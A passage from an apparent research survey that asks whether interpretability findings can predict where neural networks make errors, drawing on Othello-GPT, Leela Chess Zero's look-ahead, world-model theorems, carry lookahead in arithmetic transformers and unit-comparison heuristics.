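Suppose one layer were enough to update a finished board by one move. Each update would need the finished board from the previous move, so the model's eight layers could handle only the first 8 of the 60 moves in a full game. For the same reason, the model cannot have one component that works out every flip exactly, because that component would need its own finished results from earlier moves as input. Whatever the model takes from earlier positions has to be only partly computed, such as a colour that is probably right.

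Addition also looks sequential, but the lookahead adder avoids working through the columns one at a time. A run of columns, however long, can do only three things to an incoming carry: turn it into a 1, turn it into a 0, or leave it unchanged. The circuit can therefore summarise a long run with very little information. A run of Othello moves can change the board in an enormous number of ways, depending on the colours already there, and has no obvious summary of this kind.

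An exact method might still fit into eight layers. But local rules that are usually right, with later rules to correct their errors, seem a sensible way to use so few layers. The depth limit may therefore explain the imperfect colour rules better than any general tendency of networks to learn heuristics rather than exact methods.

### The view that heuristics are all there is

The forum post *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* argues that heuristics are the basic unit of analysis for all neural networks, including any that plan. On this view, a network generalises when it combines heuristics in ways that did not occur in its training data, and planning would be one such combination. The post recommends studying heuristics rather than features because a heuristic describes both what information is present in a part of the network and what that part does with it.

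The post describes three levels of success. The lowest is to explain one run of a model on one input, perhaps with a thousand to a million heuristics. The next is to find all the heuristics the model uses for a class of inputs, and the highest is to find every heuristic in the model. According to the post, an explanation at the lowest level may not show how the model would behave on a different input. This is a serious limitation for predicting errors, because such an explanation could account for a wrong answer only after the model had given it.

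The post also concedes that researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complex structures, so the published evidence probably makes networks look more like bags of heuristics than they are. Because the post counts any Boolean operation as a heuristic, the lookahead adder is also a bag of heuristics. The hypothesis can therefore be true of a network that makes many mistakes or none.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

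Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with an explicit search through future moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues left out the search and tested whether the network looks ahead by itself. The network, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, chooses a move in a single pass. It receives the current position, so it doesn't have to reconstruct the board. It treats each square as a token, which lets researchers intervene on one square at a time.

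The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles that have one winning first move and a known best continuation. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules might be enough to solve them, and kept the roughly 22,500 others that Leela solved. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. If Leela chooses the knight move because of the later rook move, then information stored at h4 should affect its choice.

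For each puzzle, the researchers found a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square and one layer at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the most influential other square in each puzzle reduced them by an average of only 0.55.

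One attention head often copies information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting that attention weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights. A probe with the same structure as this head predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

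Together these results are strong evidence that Leela uses future moves in the selected positions. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that it does so in every position, and they don't have a precise account of how it does so. Their filters also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

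*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe for the seventh move was only slightly accurate, so that move seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The attention head that Jenner and colleagues found appears to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurs in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7, as it would if one general rule covered all three cases. But the head matters much more in some types of puzzle than in others, especially when the line ends in checkmate. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect.

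Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which two first moves were about equally good. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other line, which suggests that Leela compares them, but Cruz could not determine whether it plans or matches sophisticated patterns. By the short-description test, Leela's look-ahead is fairly regular across time but not across types of position.

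The most important follow-up for predicting errors concerns puzzles that Leela gets wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activations after each layer into a choice of move. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. The same filters gave 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved.

Leela still looked ahead in these "forgotten puzzles". Future moves affected its output, and a probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. But 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela played a quiet move instead. The researchers suspected that late layers favour safe play, so they adjusted the activations in layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a broader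 set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment corrected Leela's answer in 519 and made it wrong in 129, so the preference for safety helps in some positions.

Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that generates Leela's training targets, and it put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move in the forgotten puzzles. The training objective would therefore have favoured the right answer, and the most likely explanation for Leela's failures is that a rule that works in ordinary games carried over to positions where it is wrong. A researcher who had found the look-ahead circuit and assumed that it decided the move would have predicted success in many puzzles that Leela failed.

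### Can a mixture of mechanisms amount to understanding?

The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz discuss such mixtures as a question about understanding, which they treat as a grasp of connections. They distinguish three kinds: conceptual understanding connects different descriptions of the same thing, state-of-the-world understanding keeps track of facts, and principled understanding connects many facts through one rule. They count Othello-GPT's board as an example of state-of-the-world understanding and the circles in small modular-addition networks as an example of principled understanding.

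They also argue that a language model uses a "motley mix" of mechanisms in parallel, some principled and others shallow, with little central control. In one of their examples, a model has a circuit for the logical form of a syllogism. But it is less likely to accept a valid argument when the content is absurd, such as one concluding that some apples are institutions, because other mechanisms respond to the content and outweigh the circuit. This resembles the forgotten puzzles. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that we can't tell from even broad success which kind of mechanism produced it, so such success cannot justify trusting the model as we would someone who had grasped the principle.

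*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) sets a lower bar for understanding. A system understands some property of its subject if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions, and understanding comes in degrees. A patchwork of local rules can therefore count as understanding, though Freeborn calls such understanding "fractured". Freeborn argues that patchworks are common because many of them fit the training data, training finds them easily, and nothing pushes the network towards a more unified solution once its error is low. Modular addition was an exception because the task has a simple structure and the training penalised large weights.

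Freeborn borrows a definition of unity from the philosopher Votsis that seems more useful here than asking what counts as "understanding". The parts of a unified theory support one another, so evidence for one part is also evidence for the others. Correct carries in the first few columns are some reason to expect a correct carry in the twentieth if a network adds by the lookahead rule, but hardly any reason if it learned each column separately. So even when the parts of an algorithm and a patchwork look identical, the two can differ in how much we can learn about the rest by testing some of the parts.

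### Which inputs the rules cover

A model's errors depend on which inputs its mechanisms, taken together, handle correctly. A complete set of local rules makes no errors, and Leela can play the wrong move even when it looks ahead. Suppose the three-digit adder lacked the part of c₃ that responds to 1 and 7 or to 3 and 5. The remaining parts would look the same, and the circuit would still get 60 of the 64 sums right, but it would output 0 for 1 + 7, 7 + 1, 3 + 5 and 5 + 3. A researcher could predict those four errors from the circuit, but only by working out which inputs the remaining parts fail to cover.

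## What do world-model theorems say about a system that lacks a world model?

Predicting the adder's four errors requires a complete list of the circuit's parts, which nobody has for a real network. The theorems about competent agents do not require such a list. They show that broad competence requires an accurate world model, so an agent without one must fail at some goal. This inference is valid, but it gives little information about errors.

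### Recovering a world model from an agent's choices

The main theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns an agent that receives a goal, observes the state of its environment and chooses actions. A transition probability P is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. A goal is either a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching a state or taking an action, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The failure rate δ is the agent's largest shortfall relative to an optimal agent on any goal up to that depth. With δ = 0.2, the agent achieves each such goal at least 80% as often as an optimal agent would.

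Theorem 1 states that anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can compute an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with a limited error:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the estimate is within 0.07 if the agent is optimal, within 0.1 if δ = 0.5, and within 0.22 if δ = 0.9. Even a poor agent gives an accurate estimate if the goals are deep enough.

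The proof uses either-or goals, which work like bets. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, which opens with probability P on each push and then closes again. Researchers let the robot choose between pressing a left button and then having the door open at most k times in 50 pushes, or pressing a right button and then having it open more than k times. The buttons don't affect the door, but pressing one commits the robot to that outcome.

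As k rises from 0 to 50, "at most k" becomes more likely and "more than k" less likely. An optimal robot switches from right to left when k reaches the median number of openings, which is close to 50P. If P is 0.5, it switches at k = 25, and 25/50 gives the correct estimate. A less capable robot may switch too early or too late, but δ limits how far off it can be, because the outcome it chooses must be at least 1 − δ times as likely as the other. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much probability can lie far from the average, converts this limit into the formula above. Fifty pushes correspond to a depth of 101, because each push involves two sub-goals and the first button press adds one more.

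Richens and colleagues prove their theorem for an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions, probabilities that stay the same over time, and a route from every state to every other. They also assume that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses at random. Othello-GPT meets few of these conditions. It receives no goals and doesn't see the board, and a game of Othello never returns to an earlier position because every move adds a disc. A language model that completes a sum in one step has no series of actions to plan. The theorem therefore applies to these models only by analogy.

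### What follows if the recovered model is wrong

Suppose the estimate for some transition is off by more than ε. The bound must then also be larger than ε, and rearranging it gives:

1 − δ < 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)ε²)

With P = 0.5, ε = 0.1 and n = 101, the right-hand side is 0.5 / (100 × 0.01) = 0.5. For at least one goal of depth 101 or less, the agent must therefore succeed less than half as often as an optimal agent. The conclusion is weaker for shallower goals, and below a depth of 51 the right-hand side exceeds 1, so the formula no longer implies any failure.

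In this example, the robot's failure is much worse than the formula implies. An estimate off by more than 0.1 means that the robot switched at k = 19 or earlier, or at k = 31 or later. If it switched at 19, it bet on at most 19 openings in 50 pushes, which wins about 6% of the time, while the opposite bet wins about 94%. The case of switching at 31 is symmetric.

Othello and arithmetic are deterministic, so every transition probability is 0 or 1. The bound is then zero, and the transition can be recovered exactly from any agent with δ below 1. Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion in their appendix, although their explanation swaps the names of the two options. If the door never opens, "at most k openings" always happens and "more than k" never does, even for k = 0. A robot that bets on "more than k" always fails at a goal that an optimal robot always achieves, so its δ is 1. Any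 other robot bets on "at most k" from k = 0, and the estimate is 0/50 = 0. If the door always opens, the switch comes at k = 50 and the estimate is 1.

This exact result depends on the proof's estimate, k/50. The algorithm printed in the paper starts at k = 1 and subtracts a half from the switching point, so it would return 0.01 and 0.99 instead. With the proof's estimate, if even one transition recovered from an agent in a deterministic world is wrong, the agent must fail completely at some goal.

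### Some goal fails, but which one?

The theorem doesn't show which goal the agent will fail or how often that goal would come up in practice. The proof narrows the search to the either-or goals about the mistaken transition, since the agent must fail one of them. But researchers can learn that the transition is mistaken only by giving the agent those goals and recording its choices, so they see the failure before they can predict it.

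Failing somewhere is also too common to reveal much about an agent. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider agents that never choose at random and respond only to the current state and the goal. They prove that any suboptimal agent of this kind does arbitrarily badly, relative to an optimal agent, on some sufficiently deep goal. For example, an agent with a very good world model might be 99% as likely as an optimal one to complete a certain step. If a goal requires that step 69 times, the agent achieves the goal less than half as often as the optimal one.

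Richens and colleagues trained agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed some goals completely, so δ was 1 and the theorem guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the researchers' procedure still recovered the transition probabilities fairly well. For goals with a depth setting of 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents with the least training data and 0.034 for those with the most. A complete failure on one goal is therefore poor evidence that an agent lacks a world model.

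Finding heuristics inside a network is also poor evidence that it lacks a world model, because the theorem concerns a model that researchers can recover from the network's behaviour. A bag of heuristics that led to the right choice for every goal would contain a world model in this sense, just as a complete set of local carry rules adds correctly. To use the contrapositive, researchers would have to show that the transitions implied by the system's choices are wrong, and the neurons found in Othello-GPT don't show this.

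Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, contains the information in a world model, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. They add that their method can underestimate what an agent knows if it has learned how its environment works but plans badly, and that a probe might find this knowledge.

### Immediate goals and the next legal move

Othello-GPT predicts one move at a time, so agents with only immediate goals may be a closer comparison. In Theorem 2, Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind doesn't need a world model. To reach a target in one step, it only has to choose the action most likely to lead there. If one action succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, the best choice is the same as if the figures were 9% and 8%. If all actions are equally likely to succeed, every choice is optimal, whatever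 the probability is. The agent's choices therefore put no limits on any individual transition probability.

The agent in Theorem 2 is given the current state, whereas Othello-GPT has to compute it from the list of moves. So the theorem doesn't imply that a model can predict legal moves without representing how moves change the board.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) assume a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules for which tokens are valid in each state and where each token leads. Othello is such a world, and so is a street map if each token is a turn. A model recovers the rules if, after every valid sequence, it can generate all the valid continuations and no others. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model does this if and only if it always gives some probability to every valid next token and none to any invalid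 one. This is because a long continuation is valid only if each token in it is valid when it comes, so a model that is right at every step is right about sequences of any length.

A model that has not recovered the rules must therefore allow an invalid token or exclude a valid one after some valid sequence. But such errors can be very rare, as Vafa and colleagues show with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and four in a row has no effect. The only illegal move is to choose a full column. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 contains no information about the board.

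On a board with 1,000 rows, each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 discs, which makes 1,001⁷ positions. In 1,000⁷ of them, no column is full and every move is legal. The share of positions in which the model cannot make a mistake is therefore:

(1,000 / 1,001)⁷ ≈ 99.3%

On a board with the usual six rows, the share would be (6/7)⁷, or about 34%. The model lacks a world model in both cases, so its high score on the tall board comes from the board's height. A test that used only the first 1,000 moves of each game on the tall board would find no errors.

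This model's mechanism predicts errors far better than the theorem does, since the theorem proves only that some sequence leads to an error. We know from the mechanism that the chance of an illegal move is the number of full columns divided by seven, and that any illegal move will be in one of those columns.

Trained models can also predict almost every next token correctly without recovering the rules. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for Manhattan taxi rides. The one trained on shortest paths almost always predicted a valid next turn, and 99% of its complete routes were valid. However, when two routes led to the same intersection and had the same destination, it usually allowed different continuations after each. It scored 0.10 out of 1 on a test of this consistency.

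Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of the model's turns with detours, which were other valid turns chosen at random. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, only 69% of its routes were valid, and with a 10% chance only 8% were. The model therefore often fails on routes with detours, but they found this by testing its behaviour rather than by examining its components. They also ran these tests on Othello-GPT, as a later section describes.

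### Do the 2026 extensions locate failures?

Several papers from 2026 extend the work of Richens and colleagues to more realistic agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents to choose at random, but its proof then requires δ below 0.5. An agent that chose between the two buttons by flipping a coin would always do at least half as well as an optimal agent, but its choices would contain no information about the door.

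Cifuentes also extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the full state. The goals still refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent might not need the true probabilities. Like the original theorem, these results imply that some goal fails, but they do not identify which one.

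*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the worst case with an average over a set of test goals. If the recovered model has a large enough average error, the agent must have a high average failure rate on those goals. This gives some information about how often the agent fails, but only on the chosen tests.

Another of Nayebi's theorems comes closer to locating failures from what is inside an agent. It concerns an agent whose memory is identical after two different histories. Suppose two Othello games lead to different boards, and D3 is a legal move on only one of them. If a model's memory is the same after both games, it has to give the same answer about D3, so it must be wrong about one of them. In general:

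average failure rate ≥ q × c(γ) / 2, where c(γ) = 4γ / (1 + 2γ)

Here q is the share of tests on which the agent's memory merges two histories that require opposite answers, and γ is how far the probability of each correct answer is above 0.5. In a deterministic game, the bound becomes q/2, so if 10% of the tests involve such a pair, the average failure rate must be at least 5%.

A researcher who knew which histories a model merges could therefore list pairs of inputs where the model gets at least one input in each pair wrong. Studies of mechanisms might help to find these pairs. For example, Othello-GPT's colour rule for A4 to D4 gives the same output for boards that differ only in the colours on B4 and C4. But Nayebi's theorem applies to everything the model retains, not to a single rule that later layers can correct.

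In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result and test it in a small maze. A corridor leads to a fork, where the agent must go up or down depending on its goal. In half of the test conditions the up and down controls are reversed, and the agent can discover this only by trying them. The theory implies that an agent without memory cannot succeed at the fork more than half the time.

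The memoryless agent did fail where the theory predicted, but the researchers had designed the maze to be difficult at that point. The theory gave only an upper limit on the success rate. The agent succeeded just 19% of the time, because contradictory training signals often left it hesitating at the fork or going back. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time. One agent with memory also received a label for the controls and still succeeded only 78% of the time, so having the necessary information was evidently not enough.

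Lu and colleagues do the most to locate gaps in an agent's world model. They construct goals for which the best possible success rate depends on just one transition, and test the agent on them. If its choices are consistent with the true probability, they certify that transition. For a certified transition and a δ below 0.5, the error is at most:

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ)

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 100, this is about 0.04, roughly half the limit from Theorem 1. Users could then be wary of any plan that relies on uncertified transitions. However, the certification algorithm needs the true probability as an input, and it finds weaknesses by testing the agent's behaviour on each transition. It cannot predict from a network's components which inputs the network will get wrong.

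### A scale for judging error predictions

Researchers who have found a mechanism can try to do more than predict that the model will fail somewhere. The table lists five kinds of success, roughly from easiest to hardest. The examples use the small bag of heuristics from the first section, in which 71 and 81 tie as answers to 47 + 34.

| Kind of success | Example |
|---|---|
| Explaining errors afterwards | After the model answers 71, researchers find that the rule for larger answers did not apply |
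| Matching the overall error rate | Researchers use the rules to predict that 8% of sums will be wrong, and about 8% are |
| Picking out the inputs that fail | Before running the model, researchers list 47 + 34 as a likely error |
| Naming the wrong answer | Researchers also predict that the model will answer 71 |
| Repairing the error | Researchers change the rule so that the model answers 81, without causing new errors |

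Explanations of errors after the fact are weak evidence, because among thousands of neurons there will nearly always be some that pushed the model towards the wrong answer. A matching error rate can also be a coincidence, since predictions could be wrong about every individual sum and still give the right number of errors.

A repair counts only if researchers also check other inputs. Suppose they lower the second operand's threshold in the rule for larger answers from 35 to 34. The bag then gives the correct answer to 47 + 34, which is 81. But if it also has a rule for units digits 5 and 4, then 79 and 89 now tie for 45 + 34, which the bag previously got right.

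Researchers also need to test their predictions on inputs they did not use to find the mechanism, label its neurons or choose thresholds. Otherwise they may only be describing errors they have already seen.

The predictions should also beat a simple baseline that requires no knowledge of the network. Suppose a model gets 50 of 1,000 sums wrong. Predicting no errors is right 95% of the time but finds none of the 50. If researchers use the mechanism to flag 100 sums, they might find 30 of the errors, but if flagging the 100 sums with the largest operands finds 25, the mechanism has helped them find only five more. For Othello, the move number could serve as a similar baseline. For predicting which wrong answer the model will give, a fair baseline would be to guess that it is always off by ten.

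## Do arithmetic errors fall where the mechanism says they should?

Nikankin and colleagues tested whether their heuristics explain Llama3-8B's mistakes, using 50 random problems that the model answers correctly and 50 that it gets wrong. They considered two ways a bag of heuristics could fail. It might contain too few neurons for some problems. Or it might contain enough, but some might not activate when they should, or might promote the right answer too weakly.

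The first explanation failed because, on average, more heuristic neurons matched a problem the model got wrong than one it got right. To test the second, the researchers added up how much all the heuristic neurons raised the logit of the correct answer on each problem. The total was slightly higher for the problems the model got right. They concluded that the main cause of errors is weak support for the correct answer, not a lack of heuristics.

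A slight difference between averages does little to identify errors. Suppose a cut-off on the total push flagged 60% of the wrong problems and 40% of the right ones. The model gets about 5% of problems wrong, so out of 1,000 problems the cut-off would flag 30 of the 50 errors, along with 380 correct answers. Only 7% of the flagged problems would be errors, compared with 5% of all problems.

The measure also leaves out the support for other answers. In the example of 47 + 34, the model could have missed the correct answer, 81, because 71 had equally many points, and a count of the support for 81 alone would not show this. Part of both differences could also come from the mix of operations if the wrong problems included more multiplications, since Llama3-8B gets 97% of additions right but only 84% of multiplications. On the scale from the previous section, this test gives only a weak explanation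 of errors after they occur.

### Chains of carries in a small adder

Models that write their answers one digit at a time allow much more precise predictions. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers. The model writes the answer from left to right, so it has to compute whether a digit will receive a carry before it has written the digits to its right.

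Three attention heads supply the information for a middle digit of the answer. For the thousands digit, one head adds the two thousands digits. Another checks whether the hundreds column produces a carry or sums to exactly 9, which means it would pass on a carry from the tens column. The third checks whether the tens column produces a carry. Quirke and Barez think the feed-forward part has memorised the right digit for each combination of these results, although they did not prove this.

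The model therefore looks back only two columns. This is enough for 45 + 55, where the carry from the units passes through one column that sums to 9, but not for 445 + 555, where it passes through two. For the thousands digit, the model looks back only to the hundreds and tens columns, which both sum to 9, so it misses the carry that starts in the units. If we follow the paper's pseudocode for this sum, every digit comes out as 0, so the predicted answer is 0 instead of 1,000.

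The model did have high loss on chains like this and low loss on the shorter ones. A second model, trained with a different random seed and optimiser, had the same weakness. The mechanism succeeds here because it specifies where the boundary lies. Someone who had never looked inside the model might guess that long chains of carries are difficult, but would not know that the difficulty starts at two 9s.

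Ordinary testing could easily miss the problem. For a given digit, such a chain occurs in only about one in 200 random sums. Quirke and Barez made these chains more common in their training data, but the average loss there was still below 0.001 on problems where a carry passes through a 9, compared with 0.021 on problems with no carry. They consider these averages uninformative because some types of problem are much more common than others. Most of the chains in the problems with a carry through a 9 were presumably short.

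A follow-up paper, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024), describes the step that the one-layer model lacks. It sorts columns into those that definitely carry, those that definitely don't, and those that are uncertain because their digits sum to 9. An uncertain column carries only if the column to its right does, as in the carry-lookahead adder.

### One-digit lookahead in language models

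Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found a similar limit in two general language models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which also read and write numbers digit by digit. They trained linear probes on the activations just before a model writes the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum. The probes read the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less well, but got the units digit right at most 24% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. The researchers inferred that the models look ahead by only one column.

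If that is correct, a model must work out from the tens digits alone whether a carry reaches the hundreds. Those digits are enough unless they sum to 9. In 147 + 255, the tens digits are 4 and 5, so the carry depends on 7 + 5 in the units. A model that looked only at the tens would have to guess whether the hundreds digit is 3 or 4. Baeumel and colleagues tested this on five new groups of 100 sums. The table shows how often each model wrote the correct hundreds digit.

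| Tens column | Example | Predicted | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 9, no carry from the units | 231 + 124 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Below 9, carry from the units | 236 + 125 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 10 or more | 252 + 163 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Exactly 9, carry from the units | 246 + 155 | 50% | 77% | 81% |
| Exactly 9, no carry from the units | 256 + 142 | 50% | 71% | 86% |

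Almost all the errors fall in the two groups where the rule predicts them. The bottom row is the strongest evidence for the rule, because it correctly predicts that the models will have difficulty with 256 + 142, while a baseline that treats sums with carries as difficult would class this sum as easy because it has no carry.

When digits are random, the tens digits add up to 9 in 10% of sums, so the rule would flag about 100 sums in 1,000. At Gemma's error rates, about 16 of those would have a wrong hundreds digit, compared with about six of the other 900, so checking only the flagged sums would find around 70% of these errors. The rule covers Mistral's errors less completely than the table suggests. On a larger set of 5,000 sums, Mistral got 5.4% of hundreds digits wrong, about twice the rate the five groups imply, so it probably also makes errors of another kind.

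The models do better than a coin flip on the difficult sums, so they must have some information about the units digits. The rule also implies that wrong hundreds digits will be one too low when there is a carry and one too high when there isn't. The accuracy figures don't test this because they don't show which wrong digit the models gave.

### More numbers, more undecided columns

The rule also makes predictions for longer sums, because adding more numbers allows larger carries. With k numbers, up to ten, a column can send on a carry of at most k − 1. The next column then leaves its own carry undecided if its digits add up to a number ending in one of the k − 1 highest digits. For two numbers, that means a sum ending in 9. For four numbers, it means a sum ending in 7, 8 or 9. The last digit of a sum of random digits is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so:

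probability that the next column leaves the carry undecided = (k − 1) / 10

This gives 10% for two numbers, 30% for four and 90% for ten.

Baeumel and colleagues calculate the share differently. Two digits have 19 possible sums, from 0 to 18, and only one of them is undecided. They treat all 19 as equally likely and predict an accuracy of 97.4% for the first digit:

(18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 0.974

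But 9 is the most common sum of two random digits, and its correct share is 10%. A coin flip in those cases gives a predicted accuracy of 95%.

The models' scores look closer to the higher figure. Gemma got 97.1% of first digits right and Mistral 94.6%, rising to 98.0% and 97.5% with one solved example in the prompt. The close match, which the paper treats as evidence for the rule, is partly luck, because two mistakes in the calculation roughly cancel. The calculation assumes that undecided columns are about half as common as they are, and that the models get only 50% of them right, when the true figure is 71% to 86%. The comparison of the five groups is therefore much better evidence.

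When one column of lookahead leaves two possible carries, a model that always chose the likelier one would do much better than one that guessed at random. Suppose four numbers have tens digits that add up to 17. The carry to the hundreds is 1 unless the units carry a 3, which happens only about 2% of the time. The table compares the accuracy of both strategies, calculated for random digits, with the models' measured accuracy on the first digit when given no solved example.

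| Numbers added | Undecided | Coin flip | Likelier option | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 95% | 96% | 95% | 97% |
| 3 | 20% | 90% | 97% | 88% | 85% |
| 4 | 30% | 85% | 95% | 79% | 83% |
| 5 | 40% | 80% | 95% | 72% | 80% |

The coin-flip column follows the decline fairly well. But with five numbers, a model that looked ahead only one column could still get about 95% of first digits right, so short lookahead alone cannot explain the decline. The models must also be using the information badly or making mistakes when they add the columns. With 11 numbers, the paper's version of the rule predicts 54%, but Gemma scores 12% and Mistral 5%. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few sums this long in training.

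Llama-3-8B shows none of these errors on three-digit sums. It scored 99% or 100% in all five groups, because it writes a three-digit answer as one token and so has to compute all the digits at once. On six-digit numbers, which take two tokens, its accuracy on the thousands digit fell sharply when a carry had to pass from the tens through a hundreds column that sums to 9, as in 111,382 + 111,634. The carry errors therefore appear where a model has to output one token before it has computed the next.

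This limits how much the result supports the bag-of-heuristics account. The experiments that found heuristic neurons used only answers that fit in one token, where this kind of error doesn't occur. The most precise predictions of where arithmetic errors fall come from a rule about lookahead, which is supported by probes. Nobody has derived those predictions from a list of heuristic neurons.

### Repairing errors with activations from another format

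The strongest result on errors that does involve heuristic neurons comes from correcting wrong answers. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues studied problems that Llama-3-8B solves in one format but not in another. Of 2,520 multiplications, the model solved 97% when they were written as Python code, 75% as plain symbols and 65% as word problems.

The researchers took problems that the model solved in code or in words but failed in symbols. They copied the activations of the shared arithmetic neurons at the last token of the successful run into the failed run. When they used the neurons that ranked among the 50 strongest in each layer for all three formats, this corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions, and 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications. It corrected about 90% of the failed divisions when the activations came from word problems, but the results were less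 consistent when they came from code.

Copying the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost no errors. The design also included a mismatched control, which copied activations from a problem with different operands. This control is more informative because it would show whether a repair requires activations specific to the answer or only some general state that helps with arithmetic. The paper's discussion of the repairs mentions only the random control.

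The repairs are weaker evidence than a forecast of the errors would be. The copied neurons are in layer 16 and later, and a linear probe can read the correct answer with more than 50% accuracy from layer 19 onwards. The activations from the successful run therefore already push towards the right answer. If the model gets 12 × 14 right in code but wrong in symbols, copying these activations from the code run into the symbol run comes close to giving it the answer, 168.

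This repair shows that the rest of the network can still produce the right answer when the shared neurons support it, so the fault must lie in those neurons' activations or in whatever sets them. But it couldn't have been used to predict the failure on 12 × 14, because the researchers had to know which problems the model got wrong before they could choose the pairs. A user could also get much the same repair for multiplication by writing the problem as code, without knowing anything about neurons.

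Another difficulty in forecasting errors from these neurons' labels is that the labels change with the problem's format. When Naganna and colleagues classified each shared neuron separately for problems in symbols, code and words, 54% of the addition neurons had the same types of heuristic in all three formats, compared with only 20% of the multiplication neurons. A list of heuristics compiled from symbolic problems might therefore predict errors in word problems poorly, even where the same neurons are involved.

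### Comparing quantities with units

Researchers have come closer to forecasting errors on a different numerical task. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" They measured how close each comparison is with a margin on a logarithmic scale:

margin = (log r₁ − log r₂) + (log s₁ − log s₂)

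Here r₁ and r₂ are the two numbers, and s₁ and s₂ are the sizes of their units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, in base-10 logarithms, the numbers contribute +1.96 and the units contribute −2. The margin is −0.04, so the second quantity is slightly larger.

The researchers tested seven open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All were accurate when the margin was large and much less accurate when it was near zero. Errors clustered where the number and the unit pointed in opposite directions and nearly cancelled out.

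A model that added the two differences exactly would always be right. To find out what language models rely on, Sasaki and colleagues fitted surrogate models, simple linear formulas that predict how strongly a language model prefers one answer to the other. They fitted each formula on 20,000 comparisons and tested it on 5,000 others. The table shows how much of the variation in Qwen3-4B-Base's preferences each formula explained for metric lengths.

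| Information in the formula | All comparisons | Close comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The true margin | 69% | 2% |
| The exact difference in numbers and in units | 71% | 6% |
| Only which number and which unit is larger | 82% | 76% |
| A broad set of simple cues | 89% | 69% |

In close comparisons, the model's preference depends mostly on which number is larger and which unit is larger, and hardly at all on the size of either difference. A formula using only those two facts predicts the model's preference on new inputs in this range, where the model makes most of its mistakes. The researchers did not test such a formula for the four arithmetic operations.

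The comparison with the true margin is less impressive than it looks, because the margin barely varies among close comparisons and so cannot explain much there. The scores also describe the strength of a preference, and a formula could fit these preferences well without predicting exactly which answers will be wrong. Most importantly, the formulas come from the models' outputs, so anyone could fit them without looking inside a model.

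The researchers also searched the model's activations for directions that carry the difference in numbers and the difference in units. They replaced the values along these directions with values from other prompts and checked whether the answer changed as it should. It did so more often with these directions than with alternatives, such as directions for the two quantities converted to a common scale. But the alternatives also beat chance, and the search itself trains the directions to produce the expected answers. Sasaki and colleagues say explicitly that neither method uniquely identifies the mechanism, so a description that predicts the model's choices well can still leave open how the model makes them.

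### Detecting errors from activations

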